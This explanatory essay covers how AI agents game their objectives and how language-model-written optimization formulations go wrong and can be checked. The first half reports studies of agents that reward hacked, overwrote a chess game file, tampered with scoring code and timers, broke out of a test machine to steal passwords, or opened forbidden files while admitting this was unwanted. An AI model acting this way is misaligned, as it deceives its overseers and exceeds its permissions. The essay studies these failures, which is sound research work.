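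In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model in 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to exploit the loopholes and began to misbehave in other settings too. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated test machine, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, but the model appeared to behave well in tests without a clear grader.

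The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against treating trained systems as reward maximizers. It defines a reward optimizer as a system that would choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The essay covers policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods in which the reward determines how strongly each attempt changes the network's weights. The reward shapes the system's habits but need not become its goal, much as people who learned good manners through praise may keep them when nobody is watching.

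Qi and colleagues' model is, or nearly is, the kind of system the essay considers unlikely. But the model's written reasoning about a grader doesn't show whether it values the score itself or has learned that pleasing graders is how to finish tasks. The distinction hardly matters to someone whose systems the model attacks, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do when there is no grader.

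Other evidence shows that trained agents differ clearly from solvers. METR found that, on one programming task, OpenAI's o3 model often wrote code to read the answers as if it had access to them, although there were none. A solver doesn't choose a plan that gains nothing unless no other plan scores better. The agent seems to have been following a habit that had worked before.

Wording also affects agents in ways that have no parallel in solvers. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which the agent could secretly consult a chess engine, but changed one sentence of the instructions. Instead of asking the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, they asked it to show its ability against other players. The agent could still win or cheat in the same ways, but cheating fell from 90% to 15% of games for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1.

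The wording of training instructions can change what a model learns from cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and sabotage. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating made this worse, while instructions that allowed it greatly reduced the other misconduct. The proposed explanation is that a model allowed to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. By contrast, a comment in a solver's input file saying that a loophole is allowed would not affect the solution.

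### Agents that know better

Like solvers, early game-playing systems had no information about what people intended. Language models usually have this information, and several evaluations have tested whether it stops them from cheating.

In February 2025, TIME reported on an experiment by Palisade Research in which models played chess against a far stronger engine. In a losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and edited the file storing the pieces' positions. This looks like the magic Wiener described, which grants wishes literally, except that the model had mentioned the fair interpretation of its task before rejecting it.

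METR asked o3 to write a fast program. The program o3 wrote found the answer the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timer. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no all 10 times. On some other tasks, it consistently judged its exploits acceptable. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR used to test this, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and over 43 times as often on another, perhaps because the tasks in the second set let it read the scoring code.

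The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five newer models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all of them sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Agents sometimes cheat while knowing that it is unwanted, but AISI thinks that some of these models may have misunderstood the rules.

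*CheatBench* tries to remove this doubt with tasks that make clear the agent is expected to work honestly. For example, a manager might be assessing the agent's skill at designing proteins, while a leftover log reveals where a colleague's designs are stored. Opening the colleague's file counts as cheating, but finding the log doesn't. In one run, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next command.

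Across ten categories of task, the cheating scores of nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In several of the tasks, honest work could not succeed, and the agents were not told this. The checker for a protein task accepted only sequences planted in advance, and the checker for a jigsaw task rejected the correct count of pieces. The scores therefore measure what an agent does when honest attempts keep failing, rather than how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

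Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the instructions, with very different results:

| Agent | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Stating the intention removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, a much larger effect than METR saw with o3 on its task. One of the reminders didn't reduce Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating. These runs give only weak evidence that models treat tests as a game in which tricks are fair, as some people suspect. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated more often, in 75% of runs compared with 62%, but finding the planted clue could cause both the suspicion and the cheating.

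### What the spread between models implies

Gray Swan, a security startup, published cheating rates for many more models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. As iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports, the rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three models appear in both this tracker and *CheatBench*:

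| Model | Gray Swan | *CheatBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Two correct solvers given the same formulation report the same best value, but these agents behaved very differently on the same tasks, so the written task alone can't explain the cheating. Capability doesn't explain it well either, because some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates. AISI also found no clear trend with capability, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. Greater ability seems to give an agent more opportunities to cheat, while its training affects how often it takes them.

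Encouragingly, the spread shows that developers can build very capable agents that rarely cheat on a given set of tests, though those agents might cheat more elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra had a cheating rate of 47% in *CheatBench*, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's tests. Because the tests were different, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the new version. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's own software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

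### Better objectives and weaker optimization

The most direct response, for both solvers and trained agents, is to repair the objective. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found eight recurring flaws in the tests used to score agents and argued that designers should make scoring secure from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic suggested that its newer models behaved better in simulations of recent security incidents because of better training environments. It added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

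Developers could repair the objective by penalizing a model whenever a monitor detects cheating, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the loophole and then fix the scoring code. The two repairs can be equivalent for a solver, as with the empty nursing shifts, but they differ in training because the monitor is itself a proxy.

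Another response is to optimize less. Developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. Both methods limit the damage from a bad objective but lose some of the benefit of a good one. Marklund and colleagues cite another method, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary options. In the example with 1,000 policies, picking at random from the top 10% gives an average true reward of 0.99 and a 1% chance of disaster, which is far better than any row of the earlier table.

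The quantilizer does well there because choosing from the top tenth can't make any option more than ten times as likely as in a random draw, however high its proxy score. How much protection this gives depends on how safe the ordinary options are, and small risks add up over repeated choices. An agent that made 100 such choices, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

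### Treating the objective as evidence

A third approach, *inverse reward design*, changes how the agent interprets its objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it in 2017. Designers write an objective with certain situations in mind, and usually choose one that works well in those situations. The agent can therefore treat the stated objective as evidence about the true one:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective, situations considered) × P(true objective)

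Suppose all the saws in the workshop were equally quiet when the owner wrote the profit objective. A new saw would add 10 a week to profit, but it is loud. An ordinary solver would choose it. An agent that uses inverse reward design might think the owner is equally likely not to mind the noise or to be willing to pay 50 a week to avoid it. The agent can't tell which is true from the fact that noise is missing from the objective, because noise made no difference to any choice the owner was considering. The expected loss from noise is half of 50, so the new saw is worth 10 − 25 = −15 a week on average, and an agent that can't ask the owner should not choose it. If the agent can ask at no cost, it gains 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5 a week.

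The answer changes if the workshop already had both loud and quiet saws, because an owner who hated noise would then probably have included it in the objective. If such an owner would forget it one time in ten, and an owner who didn't mind noise would always leave it out, the chance that this owner minds noise falls from 50% to 9%. The new saw is then worth about 5.5 on average, and an agent that can't ask should choose it. The meaning of an omission therefore depends on what the designer was thinking about.

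This interpretation also helps when an objective contains mistaken beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people's objectives often mix things they want for their own sake with things they think will help them get those. An owner might reward hours of sawing because sawing usually makes money. An agent that took the reward literally would saw wood nobody needed, while one that treated it as evidence of what the owner wanted might work out that the goal was money.

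The agent still has to consider that noise might matter and guess which situations the designer had in mind. Language models make both easier because they encode a lot of information about what people usually care about. But an agent that is too cautious about anything new will reject most good ideas or ask questions constantly. It also has to identify whose intentions count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that developers, users and the people a system affects often want different things, and better inference about one group's wishes doesn't resolve that conflict.

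Inverse reward design also assumes that the agent will act on its best estimate of what the designer wants. This assumption failed for o3. The model could tell METR that its plan went against the user's intention, so a better estimate of that intention would not have stopped it.

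## How often formulations written by language models are wrong

Dantzig and the energy modellers wrote their own formulations. Language models now often do this work. A user describes a problem in words, and the language model writes the mathematics and the code that passes it to a solver. This is appealing, according to *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), because the work otherwise takes an optimization expert, a programmer and people who know the business, and even a modest change in requirements can force them to revise the mathematical model and the code.

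A language model has to translate the description into mathematics and then the mathematics into code, and it can make a mistake in either step. If the description calls for exactly two nurses on a shift and the constraint is at most two, the first step went wrong. In other cases the mathematics is right but the code is wrong. Suppose the workshop plans several weeks ahead, and the mathematics sets its opening stock of wood to zero. If the code creates a variable for the opening stock but never sets it to zero, the solver can start the first week with any amount of free wood.

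### What a matching value proves

The status "optimal" applies only to the formulation the solver received, so it is not evidence that the language model translated the problem description correctly. Researchers therefore test generated programs on benchmarks that pair each problem description with its optimal value. A program passes if its value matches, often to within about one part in a million.

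A mismatch shows that either the program or the reference value is wrong, but a match doesn't prove that the program is correct. Suppose the workshop's description says that customers will buy at most 40 chairs, and the language model leaves this out. The solver still returns the correct plan, 20 tables and 20 chairs, and the correct profit of 1,000. Later the owner hires a helper and enters 160 hours of labour instead of 100. The solver now returns 5 tables and 50 chairs, for a profit of 1,150. Ten of the chairs won't sell, so the owner earns only 950, when 10 tables and 40 chairs would have earned 1,100.

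*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a rule that turns any set of data into a problem to solve. It defines a generated model as correct if, for every possible set of data, an optimal answer to the generated problem converts into an optimal answer to the reference problem and vice versa, or neither problem has an optimum. Testing on one set of data can't establish this. When the researchers compared values on five random sets of data per model, more than 60% of the models couldn't be compared because the random data made the problems infeasible. Among the rest, 5.89% of pairs got different verdicts on different data.

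The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation showing that a language model can reach exactly the right value with only half of the reference constraints in its formulation.

### Comparing two feasible sets

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes wrong formulations by comparing the feasible set of the generated formulation with that of the reference. If the objective is right, the outcome depends on how the two sets overlap.

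If the generated feasible set contains the whole reference set and more, it is a relaxation, so the reported value can be too good and the answer may break a constraint that the language model left out. If the generated set is too small, every answer in it is workable, but the best one may be missing. If it is empty, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. If each set contains answers that the other lacks, the reported value can be too good, too bad or exactly right. A value that is too good always comes from an unworkable answer, but a value that is too bad or exactly right can come from a workable or an unworkable one.

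The workshop with its original wood and labour limits gives an example of each:

| Error in the generated formulation | Generated set | Solver's plan | Reported profit | Can the workshop do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour limit missing | Too large | 60 chairs | 1,200 | No |
| Invented limit of 10 chairs | Too small | 25 tables, 10 chairs | 950 | Yes, but it earns 50 less than the best plan |
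| Labour limit missing, and wood per chair misread as 2.4 | Different | 50 chairs | 1,000 | No |

In the last row, the misread figure rules out the true best plan of 20 tables and 20 chairs, which seems to need 128 units of wood. The missing labour limit allows a plan of 50 chairs, which would take 150 hours. Together, the two errors still give the correct objective value, so a test based only on that value would pass an impossible plan.

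Comparing the sets of answers that two formulations allow doesn't catch errors in the objective, such as minimizing profit instead of maximizing it. The language model may also use different variables from the reference formulation, such as hours spent on chairs instead of the number of chairs, so someone has to translate the answers before comparing them.

### What experts found in 6,292 outputs

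Li and colleagues took 484 problems from five families of benchmarks and gave each to 13 language models, some general and some trained for optimization. Experts then checked all 6,292 outputs against the descriptions. They didn't count a formulation as wrong if it was written differently but meant the same thing. The errors fall into four families, which the study divides into 83 specific types:

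| Family | Example | Outputs affected | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong sign reverses the goal | 92 | 1.5% |
| Variables | A count of whole items can take fractions | 1,126 | 17.9% |
| Constraints | "Exactly two" becomes "at most two" | 571 | 9.1% |
| Implementation | The code omits a constraint that the mathematics contains | 675 | 10.7% |

One output can contain errors from several families, so these counts imply that between 18% and 39% of the outputs had at least one error.

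Many of those outputs would have passed the usual test, which checks whether the output's value matches the reference. Li and colleagues report that, for the worst of the 13 models, 31.1% of the outputs that matched were wrong formulations.

How much a wrong formulation matters depends on the error. If the workshop can sell only whole pieces of furniture but the formulation allows fractions, the experts would mark it as wrong. With 120 units of wood, the solver would still return exactly 20 tables and 20 chairs, but with 121 units it would return 20.375 tables. The experts judged whether each formulation had the right structure, so their labels include errors that did no harm on the test data but might on other data.

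Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints as the most common error, ahead of wrong variable types, while the table shows the reverse order. A strict rule about fractions could explain part of the difference, since it catches variable errors that never affect an answer.

### Answers that fail verification

Checking the plan itself is more informative than checking its value. Wang, Song and colleagues did this with CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 problems such as timetables, delivery routes and number puzzles. It has 4,577 instances, which are versions of the problems with different data. Three language models each wrote one program per problem, and each program had 256 seconds to solve each instance of its problem. A verifier checked the returned answers. The results cover the 2,565 instances that the reference solver could settle in time.

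The language models wrote each program in three ways. In the plain Python version, they wrote the search procedure as well as the rules of the problem. In the other two versions, they wrote only a formulation, either in Python or in the modelling language MiniZinc, and a solver from Google's OR-Tools package searched for the answer. The table gives the share of returned answers that passed, with the share of all instances solved correctly in brackets.

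| Language model | Plain Python | Python and OR-Tools | MiniZinc and OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% (63.4%) | 89.3% (70.2%) | 92.4% (52.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% (60.6%) | 87.8% (71.6%) | 92.5% (54.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% (29.1%) | 83.9% (43.9%) | 88.8% (30.0%) |

Even with a reliable solver, roughly one in nine answers returned by the two stronger models was wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures are less certain because, for Python and OR-Tools, another table in the paper lists more than twice as many wrong answers as this one implies. The higher count would lower the model's pass rate from 84% to about 71%.

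A solver improves the pass rate because any answer it returns meets the constraints that the language model wrote. Plain Python programs don't guarantee this. One GPT-5.3-Codex program was supposed to arrange squares without overlap, but when it ran out of time it returned them all stacked in the same corner. A DeepSeek-V3.2 program for a chess puzzle fell back on a simple path across the board, with a code comment to "hope for the best". MiniZinc programs had the highest pass rate partly because MiniZinc rejects many malformed models before the solver starts, which also left more instances without an answer.

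In the Python and OR-Tools version, most wrong answers weren't merely second-best plans. The verifier found that 83.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's wrong answers broke the reference constraints, as did 87.9% of GPT-5.3-Codex's and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers examined the 12 problems that produced about 90% of these cases and traced them to four causes:

- In 38% of the cases, the formulation left out one or more constraints, typically from a long description.
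- In 36%, the program reported its answer in a form that the verifier read differently.
- In 16%, the language model recognized a familiar type of problem and used its standard constraints instead of the ones described.
- In 10%, it misread a special value in the data, such as a zero or −1.

The 36% weaken the headline figure. For example, in a problem about matching kidney donors with patients, all three language models marked an unmatched pair by pointing it to itself, and the verifier rejected this. A hospital could have understood the answer, so the formulation may have allowed exactly the right decisions.

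Some formulations were too strict in one respect and too loose in another. In one problem, a traveller has to buy a list of goods as cheaply as possible and can skip cities. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 required the route to include every city, as in the similar travelling salesman problem. The researchers attribute about half of the rejected answers on this problem to the extra requirement and half to a missing link between the purchases and the route. By their own account of feasible sets, the extra requirement can't fully explain its half, because it only removes routes and on its own would lead to a legal but more expensive trip.

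The programs went through up to four rounds of correction, but the feedback covered crashes, badly formatted output and slow runs. A formulation with a missing constraint runs normally and the solver reports an optimum, so this feedback would not reveal the omission. All three language models failed on several of the same problems, which suggests that the wording of the descriptions was partly responsible.

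Asking for faster programs sometimes made the results less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate with Python and OR-Tools fell from 83.9% to 67.8%, while the other two models' rates hardly changed on average. On one production problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added an unproven limit to narrow the search. The limit excluded the optimum on many instances, and the share solved correctly fell from 100% to 43%.

### Landing outside the true feasible set

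An answer can violate a constraint without scoring better for it. Of the 100 problems in CP-SynC-XL, 58 have no objective, so the solver stops once it finds an answer that meets the written constraints. If a constraint is missing, the answer may violate it because nothing ruled that out. As with the tied plans in the workshop, nothing favors the bad answer over a good one. The chance of a bad answer depends on the solver's method and on what share of the answers allowed by the generated formulation violate the true constraints.

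The other 42 problems have an objective to maximize or minimize, so exploitation is possible there too. Comparing objective values distinguishes it from indifference. If the returned answer scores better than the true optimum, the solver exploited the omission. If it scores the same or worse, or the problem has no objective, the solver only happened to return an answer outside the true feasible region.

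Wang and colleagues don't divide the broken constraints in this way, so the 83.8%, which is the share of wrong answers that fell outside the reference set, doesn't measure how often a solver exploited a loophole. It also doesn't measure cheating by the language models, which in most of these cases had apparently just misread or overlooked part of the description.

### From crashes to wrong answers

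Formulation errors become more prominent as language models get better at writing code that runs. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model that can run its program, read the solver's output and revise, in up to eight turns. The trained model passed an average of 70% of problems across eight benchmarks, compared with 36% for the untrained model with the same tools.

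Before training, crashes and other code errors made up 66.2% of the model's failures. After training, they made up 14.3%, and programs that ran but returned the wrong value made up 53.4%. There were far fewer failures after training, so these shares don't mean that training produced more wrong formulations. Counting every problem equally, the trained model passed about 80%, with code errors on roughly 3% of all problems and wrong values on roughly 11%. A program that crashes doesn't return a value, so fixing the crash can reveal a mistake that was already there.

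The 80% also includes any wrong formulation that happened to give the right value. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and call agreement on the value a practical proxy, not a certificate. Training uses the same proxy. A program earns 1 point for the right value and at most 0.3 for using the required format, so training reinforces any formulation that gives the right value, even if it is missing a constraint.

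Running the code helps a language model fix crashes much more than it helps it fix errors in meaning. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *syntactic* if the code fails to run or the solver finds the problem infeasible, and *semantic* if the code returns a value but misrepresents the problem. Semantic errors were more common on IndustryOR, a benchmark of problems from industry. When the language model reviewed its own work three times, it corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors and 21.4% of the semantic ones. These percentages are probably based on few cases, since most of the paper's accuracy figures for IndustryOR correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 42. The difference still makes sense, because a missing constraint doesn't produce an error message the way a crash does. Peran and colleagues cite a much wider gap between the share of models that run and the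 share that are correct, measured on harder problems in work on a checking method called ReLoop.

SemOPT trains a second language model to judge whether a program fits its description, and searches for a new formulation when the score is low. With the same language model writing the programs, accuracy on IndustryOR rose from 47.6% to 64.3%. The judge was trained on programs sorted by whether their values matched the reference, along with deliberately damaged copies of the matching ones. A wrong formulation whose value matched by chance would therefore have been used as a good example. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that checking values can count a wrong formulation as correct, so they also compared the formulations themselves on 100 linear programs, partly by human audit. In that comparison, SemOPT still did better than the strongest of the specially trained models.

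### What benchmarks show about industrial use

Benchmarks are useful for comparing language models on the same descriptions, but a single score is a poor guide to how a model will do on a new problem. In Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 passed 95% of the problems in one benchmark, 73% in IndustryOR and 31% in another. Scores also go out of date quickly. Peran and colleagues list 57% as the best published result on IndustryOR, well below GPT-5's 73%, though the two figures may come from different versions of the benchmark. The language models in all these studies have successors, which probably make fewer errors.

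The reference answers are often wrong as well. Peran and colleagues report that between 15% and 54% of benchmark annotations contain errors, and they conclude that published accuracies are optimistic upper bounds. Published accuracies can also be too low, because a correct formulation is marked wrong when the reference value is wrong. If a fifth of the reference values were wrong, a perfect modeller would score only 80%. The survey reports an error rate of at least 20% for one set of complex linear programs and a best score of 85.8% on it. That score is above 80%, so either some of the errors don't affect the reference value, the benchmark had been corrected, or the best system reproduced some of the errors.

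Real requests are also less tidy than most benchmark problems. *ORGEval* tested language models on two descriptions of each problem, one that laid out the variables and the objective under headings and one in ordinary prose. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 63% on the structured descriptions and 46% on the prose. Both figures are low partly because the test counts some formulations as wrong that would give the right answer. The drop between the two styles matters more here, since a manager's request is likely to look like the prose.

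Even the prose problem descriptions contain everything that the reference formulation needs. Dantzig's doctor didn't mention salt because everybody knew about it, and a formulation can match a description perfectly and still miss an unstated requirement like that. A human analyst would normally ask questions. PEARL's training covers conversations with a solver but not with a user, so its results can't show whether a language model would notice that something was missing. Lu and colleagues add that public benchmarks contain few problems that involve uncertain data or depend on the details of one company's business.

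Errors matter even more when a formulation is reused. A benchmark usually runs a formulation once, on small amounts of data written into the description. A company might run it every week for years on new data, and a constraint that didn't bind in the test can start to bind at any time, as the limit on chairs did when the owner hired a helper.

Some companies already use such systems. Peran and colleagues report that one at Microsoft answers questions about supply chains with 93% accuracy, though accuracy may differ in other settings. These rates don't show whether a company should prefer a human analyst, because people make the same mistakes, as experts did when they wrote the energy models that had unintended storage cycling.

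## Finding and closing loopholes

The oldest way to find a mistake in a formulation is to solve it and look at the answer. An analyst runs the solver, looks for anything absurd in the plan, adds a constraint that rules it out, and runs the solver again. Dantzig repaired his diet model this way three times.

### The solve-and-repair cycle

The cycle works because recognizing a bad plan is much easier than listing every requirement in advance. Dantzig's doctor hadn't thought to set a maximum for salt, but anyone could see that a diet with 200 bouillon cubes was wrong. The solver's plan is also the right one to inspect, because if leaving out constraints improves the reported value, every optimal plan violates at least one of them.

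The analyst doesn't have to find every missing requirement. If the objective and the data are right, and every constraint the analyst adds is a real requirement, each new formulation is still a relaxation of the intended problem, but a tighter one. So the first answer that meets all the real requirements is the best plan for the intended problem, even if dozens of them are still missing from the model. The missing requirements may start to matter when the data change, though.

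Each repair rules out the current answer, and the solver moves to the best one that remains, which may use a different loophole. When Dantzig capped bran, molasses took its place. If 20 foods had shared bran's profile, capping them one at a time might have taken 20 rounds, but limiting what they had in common would have taken only one. Each repair also worsens the reported value or leaves it unchanged, so an analyst whose boss is watching the profit figure has a reason to stop early.

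It is easy to stop too early because the answers tend to look less absurd as the cycle goes on. In the workshop without a labour limit, capping chairs at 40 changes the plan from 60 chairs to 10 tables and 40 chairs. The cap is a real requirement, but it removes the only number that looked strange, even though the new plan still needs 140 hours of labour.

The cycle also tends to miss constraints that are too strict, because they can make a plan worse without making it look absurd.

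### Making a wrong plan look wrong

Much of Brown and Rosenthal's practical advice gives people more chances to notice a plan that is plausible but wrong. They tell analysts to have a non-analyst read the problem summary aloud and then explain it back. They also recommend printing results in the format the planners already use. If the workshop's owner normally plans with a timesheet, 140 hours will stand out on it, even though "10 tables and 40 chairs" looks reasonable.

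They also want analysts to explain the dual problem in words, and consider a model unready for use if nobody can. In the second draft of the workshop model, which limits chairs but not labour, the dual has prices of 7.5 for wood and 5 for the chair limit, but none for labour. That would mean extra labour is worth nothing to the workshop, which an owner who has ever paid overtime would know is wrong.

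Brown and Rosenthal like constraints that the solver can break at a stated price, because "there is no such thing as an infinitely valuable constraint". Suppose the owner of the complete workshop model allows overtime at 4 per hour and then gets an order for 40 chairs. With a fixed limit of 100 hours, the solver would report only that the problem is infeasible. With the priced limit, it returns 10 tables and 40 chairs, with 40 hours of overtime and a profit of 940. The owner can now see that the order lowers profit by 60 compared with the usual plan. But if nobody is available to work the extra hours, the priced limit is a loophole. If overtime were priced below 2.5 per hour, the solver would schedule it even without the order.

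A small change in the data can completely change the best plan, so some modelers also add constraints that keep a new plan close to the last one. One such constraint allows at most three changes among a set of yes-or-no decisions. Modelers do this to keep the client's trust. It also means people have already inspected most of each new plan, although any mistake they missed in the unchanged part will remain.

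Textbook sensitivity analysis uses a single solution to calculate how the answer would change with new data. Brown and Rosenthal call it "bunk" for most real work, where many inputs change at once. They advise changing the data and solving the model again, many times. Researchers have since built automatic tests on the same principle.

### Changing a number and watching the result

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, test formulations that language models write. The language model first lists what the problem description contains, then writes the mathematics, then the code, and finally checks the code against the description. If the code crashes, or the solver finds the problem infeasible or unbounded, the language model sees the details and tries again. ReLoop then looks for missing parts:

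1. The language model lists the constraints, costs and revenues in the description, along with the number that governs each.
2. ReLoop changes one of these numbers drastically and solves again. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, for example, or a demand by 100.
3. It computes r = |z′ − z| / |z|, where z is the original best value and z′ the new one.
4. If r is below 5%, it treats the part as missing, and the language model tries to repair the code. Between 5% and 30%, it records the result and does nothing. If r is above 30%, or the problem becomes infeasible, the part counts as present.

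In the complete workshop model, cutting available labour from 100 hours to 0.1 lowers the best profit from 1,000 to 1.5, so the labour limit passes the test. If the code omits the limit, the same cut leaves the profit at 1,200, and ReLoop reports the omission. The test doesn't require a known correct answer.

ReLoop guards against bad repairs by cancelling any that change the best value by more than 4%, but this safeguard seems to block some good repairs too. Restoring the workshop's labour limit lowers the reported profit by 17%, so under the published rule ReLoop would find the omission and then cancel the repair.

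Lian and colleagues also built a benchmark of 190 retail inventory problems, in which limits on shelf life, storage and delivery times interact. DeepSeek-V3.2's code returned a feasible answer on 91.1% of them, but the right value on only one (0.5%). With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest language model in the study, ReLoop raised the share of programs that ran successfully from 72.1% to 100%, and the share with the right value from 22.6% to 31.1%. More than two thirds of the final programs still ran but gave a wrong answer. Newer language models would probably do better.

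On these problems, Claude's gain in accuracy came entirely from the four-stage writing process, and the tests that change numbers added nothing. Most of the remaining formulations had the wrong structure throughout but still reacted plausibly when a number changed. The tests helped more on 203 shorter problems, where a typical error was one missing piece. They raised Claude's accuracy on those problems from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and making 2 correct answers wrong.

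The same language model writes the code and lists the constraints to test, so a requirement it overlooks in the description can be missing from both. ReLoop can also report a constraint as missing when it is present. Suppose the workshop could make stools, which need as much wood and labour as chairs but earn only 5 each, and customers would buy at most 30 stools. The best plan contains no stools, so cutting the limit from 30 to 0.03 changes nothing, and ReLoop reports the limit as missing.

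### Tests that a correct formulation can't fail

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that no choice of threshold can solve this problem, because the test flags some correct formulations at any threshold above zero and never flags anything at zero. They replace the threshold with predictions from duality and sensitivity analysis. Each number in a description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, which determines how a correct formulation can react when the number changes.

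For example, more labour can never lower the workshop's best profit, because every plan that was possible with 100 hours is still possible with 200. Suppose the code has the labour constraint backwards, so that plans must use at least 100 hours. The solver returns 60 chairs for a profit of 1,200. Raising the number from 100 to 200 makes the problem infeasible, because there is only enough wood for 60 chairs, which take 180 hours. Extra labour can't rule out a plan that was already possible, so this result proves that the formulation is wrong.

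The prediction allows the profit to stay the same, so the unused stool limit doesn't cause a false alarm. But this also means the test can miss an error if it doesn't change the number far enough. With 150 hours, the backwards formulation still returns 60 chairs and passes.

Other tests in the set rely on similar facts:

- If a problem has only costs, setting every requirement to zero must bring the total cost to exactly zero.
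- Making an activity more and more expensive must eventually give the same result as banning it.
- If two products appear in the same constraints, swapping all their numbers must leave the best value unchanged.
- If cutting a resource to zero makes a trusted reference formulation infeasible, it must do the same to the formulation under test.

The main test for missing constraints is to run the code on a problem that should have no feasible plan. For example, if a workshop has promised a customer 24 chairs but has zero hours of labour, no plan is feasible, but code without a labour limit still returns one.

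Li and Hai ran the tests on 326 correct formulations from a public benchmark and on 6,947 copies, each with one deliberate error. They also ran their own version of ReLoop's threshold test. The table shows the share of formulations that each method flagged.

| Formulation | Li and Hai's tests, with a reference | Li and Hai's tests, no reference | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
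| Constraint backwards | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimizing and maximizing confused | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

With a reference, the tests found 56.1% of the errors in five core classes (the four in the middle of the table, plus swapped limits). Checking one formulation took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds. The tests also caught 40.4% of the errors that no comparison of values could find because they left the best value unchanged.

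### Errors that these tests can't see

No test of this kind can detect that the whole objective has been doubled, but this is harmless because the best plan stays the same. The tests also miss an added constraint if it never binds at the numbers they try. Such a constraint does no harm at those numbers, though it might at others.

Mistakes in units are more serious. Suppose the code multiplies the wood needed per chair by ten, so that a chair takes 20 units instead of 2. The best plan is then 30 tables for a profit of 900. Changing any single number still moves the result in the right direction, because the formulation would be correct for a workshop whose chairs really took 20 units. The swap test, which exchanges all the numbers for tables and chairs, exposes the mistake. A correct formulation still gives a best profit of 1,000 after the swap. In the faulty one, the factor of ten now multiplies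 the 4 units of wood originally listed for a table, and the best profit drops from 900 to about 690. The test can't be used for a product that has no counterpart to swap with.

The 0% for missing constraints is the most important number in the table, because a new problem usually has no reference formulation. Without one, the tests have to infer from the formulation itself what should become infeasible, and they can't infer this from a constraint that is missing. The analyst can use the threshold test, which reports most omissions but also flags more than half of all correct formulations, or Li and Hai's tests, which raise no false alarms but find no omissions without a reference formulation.

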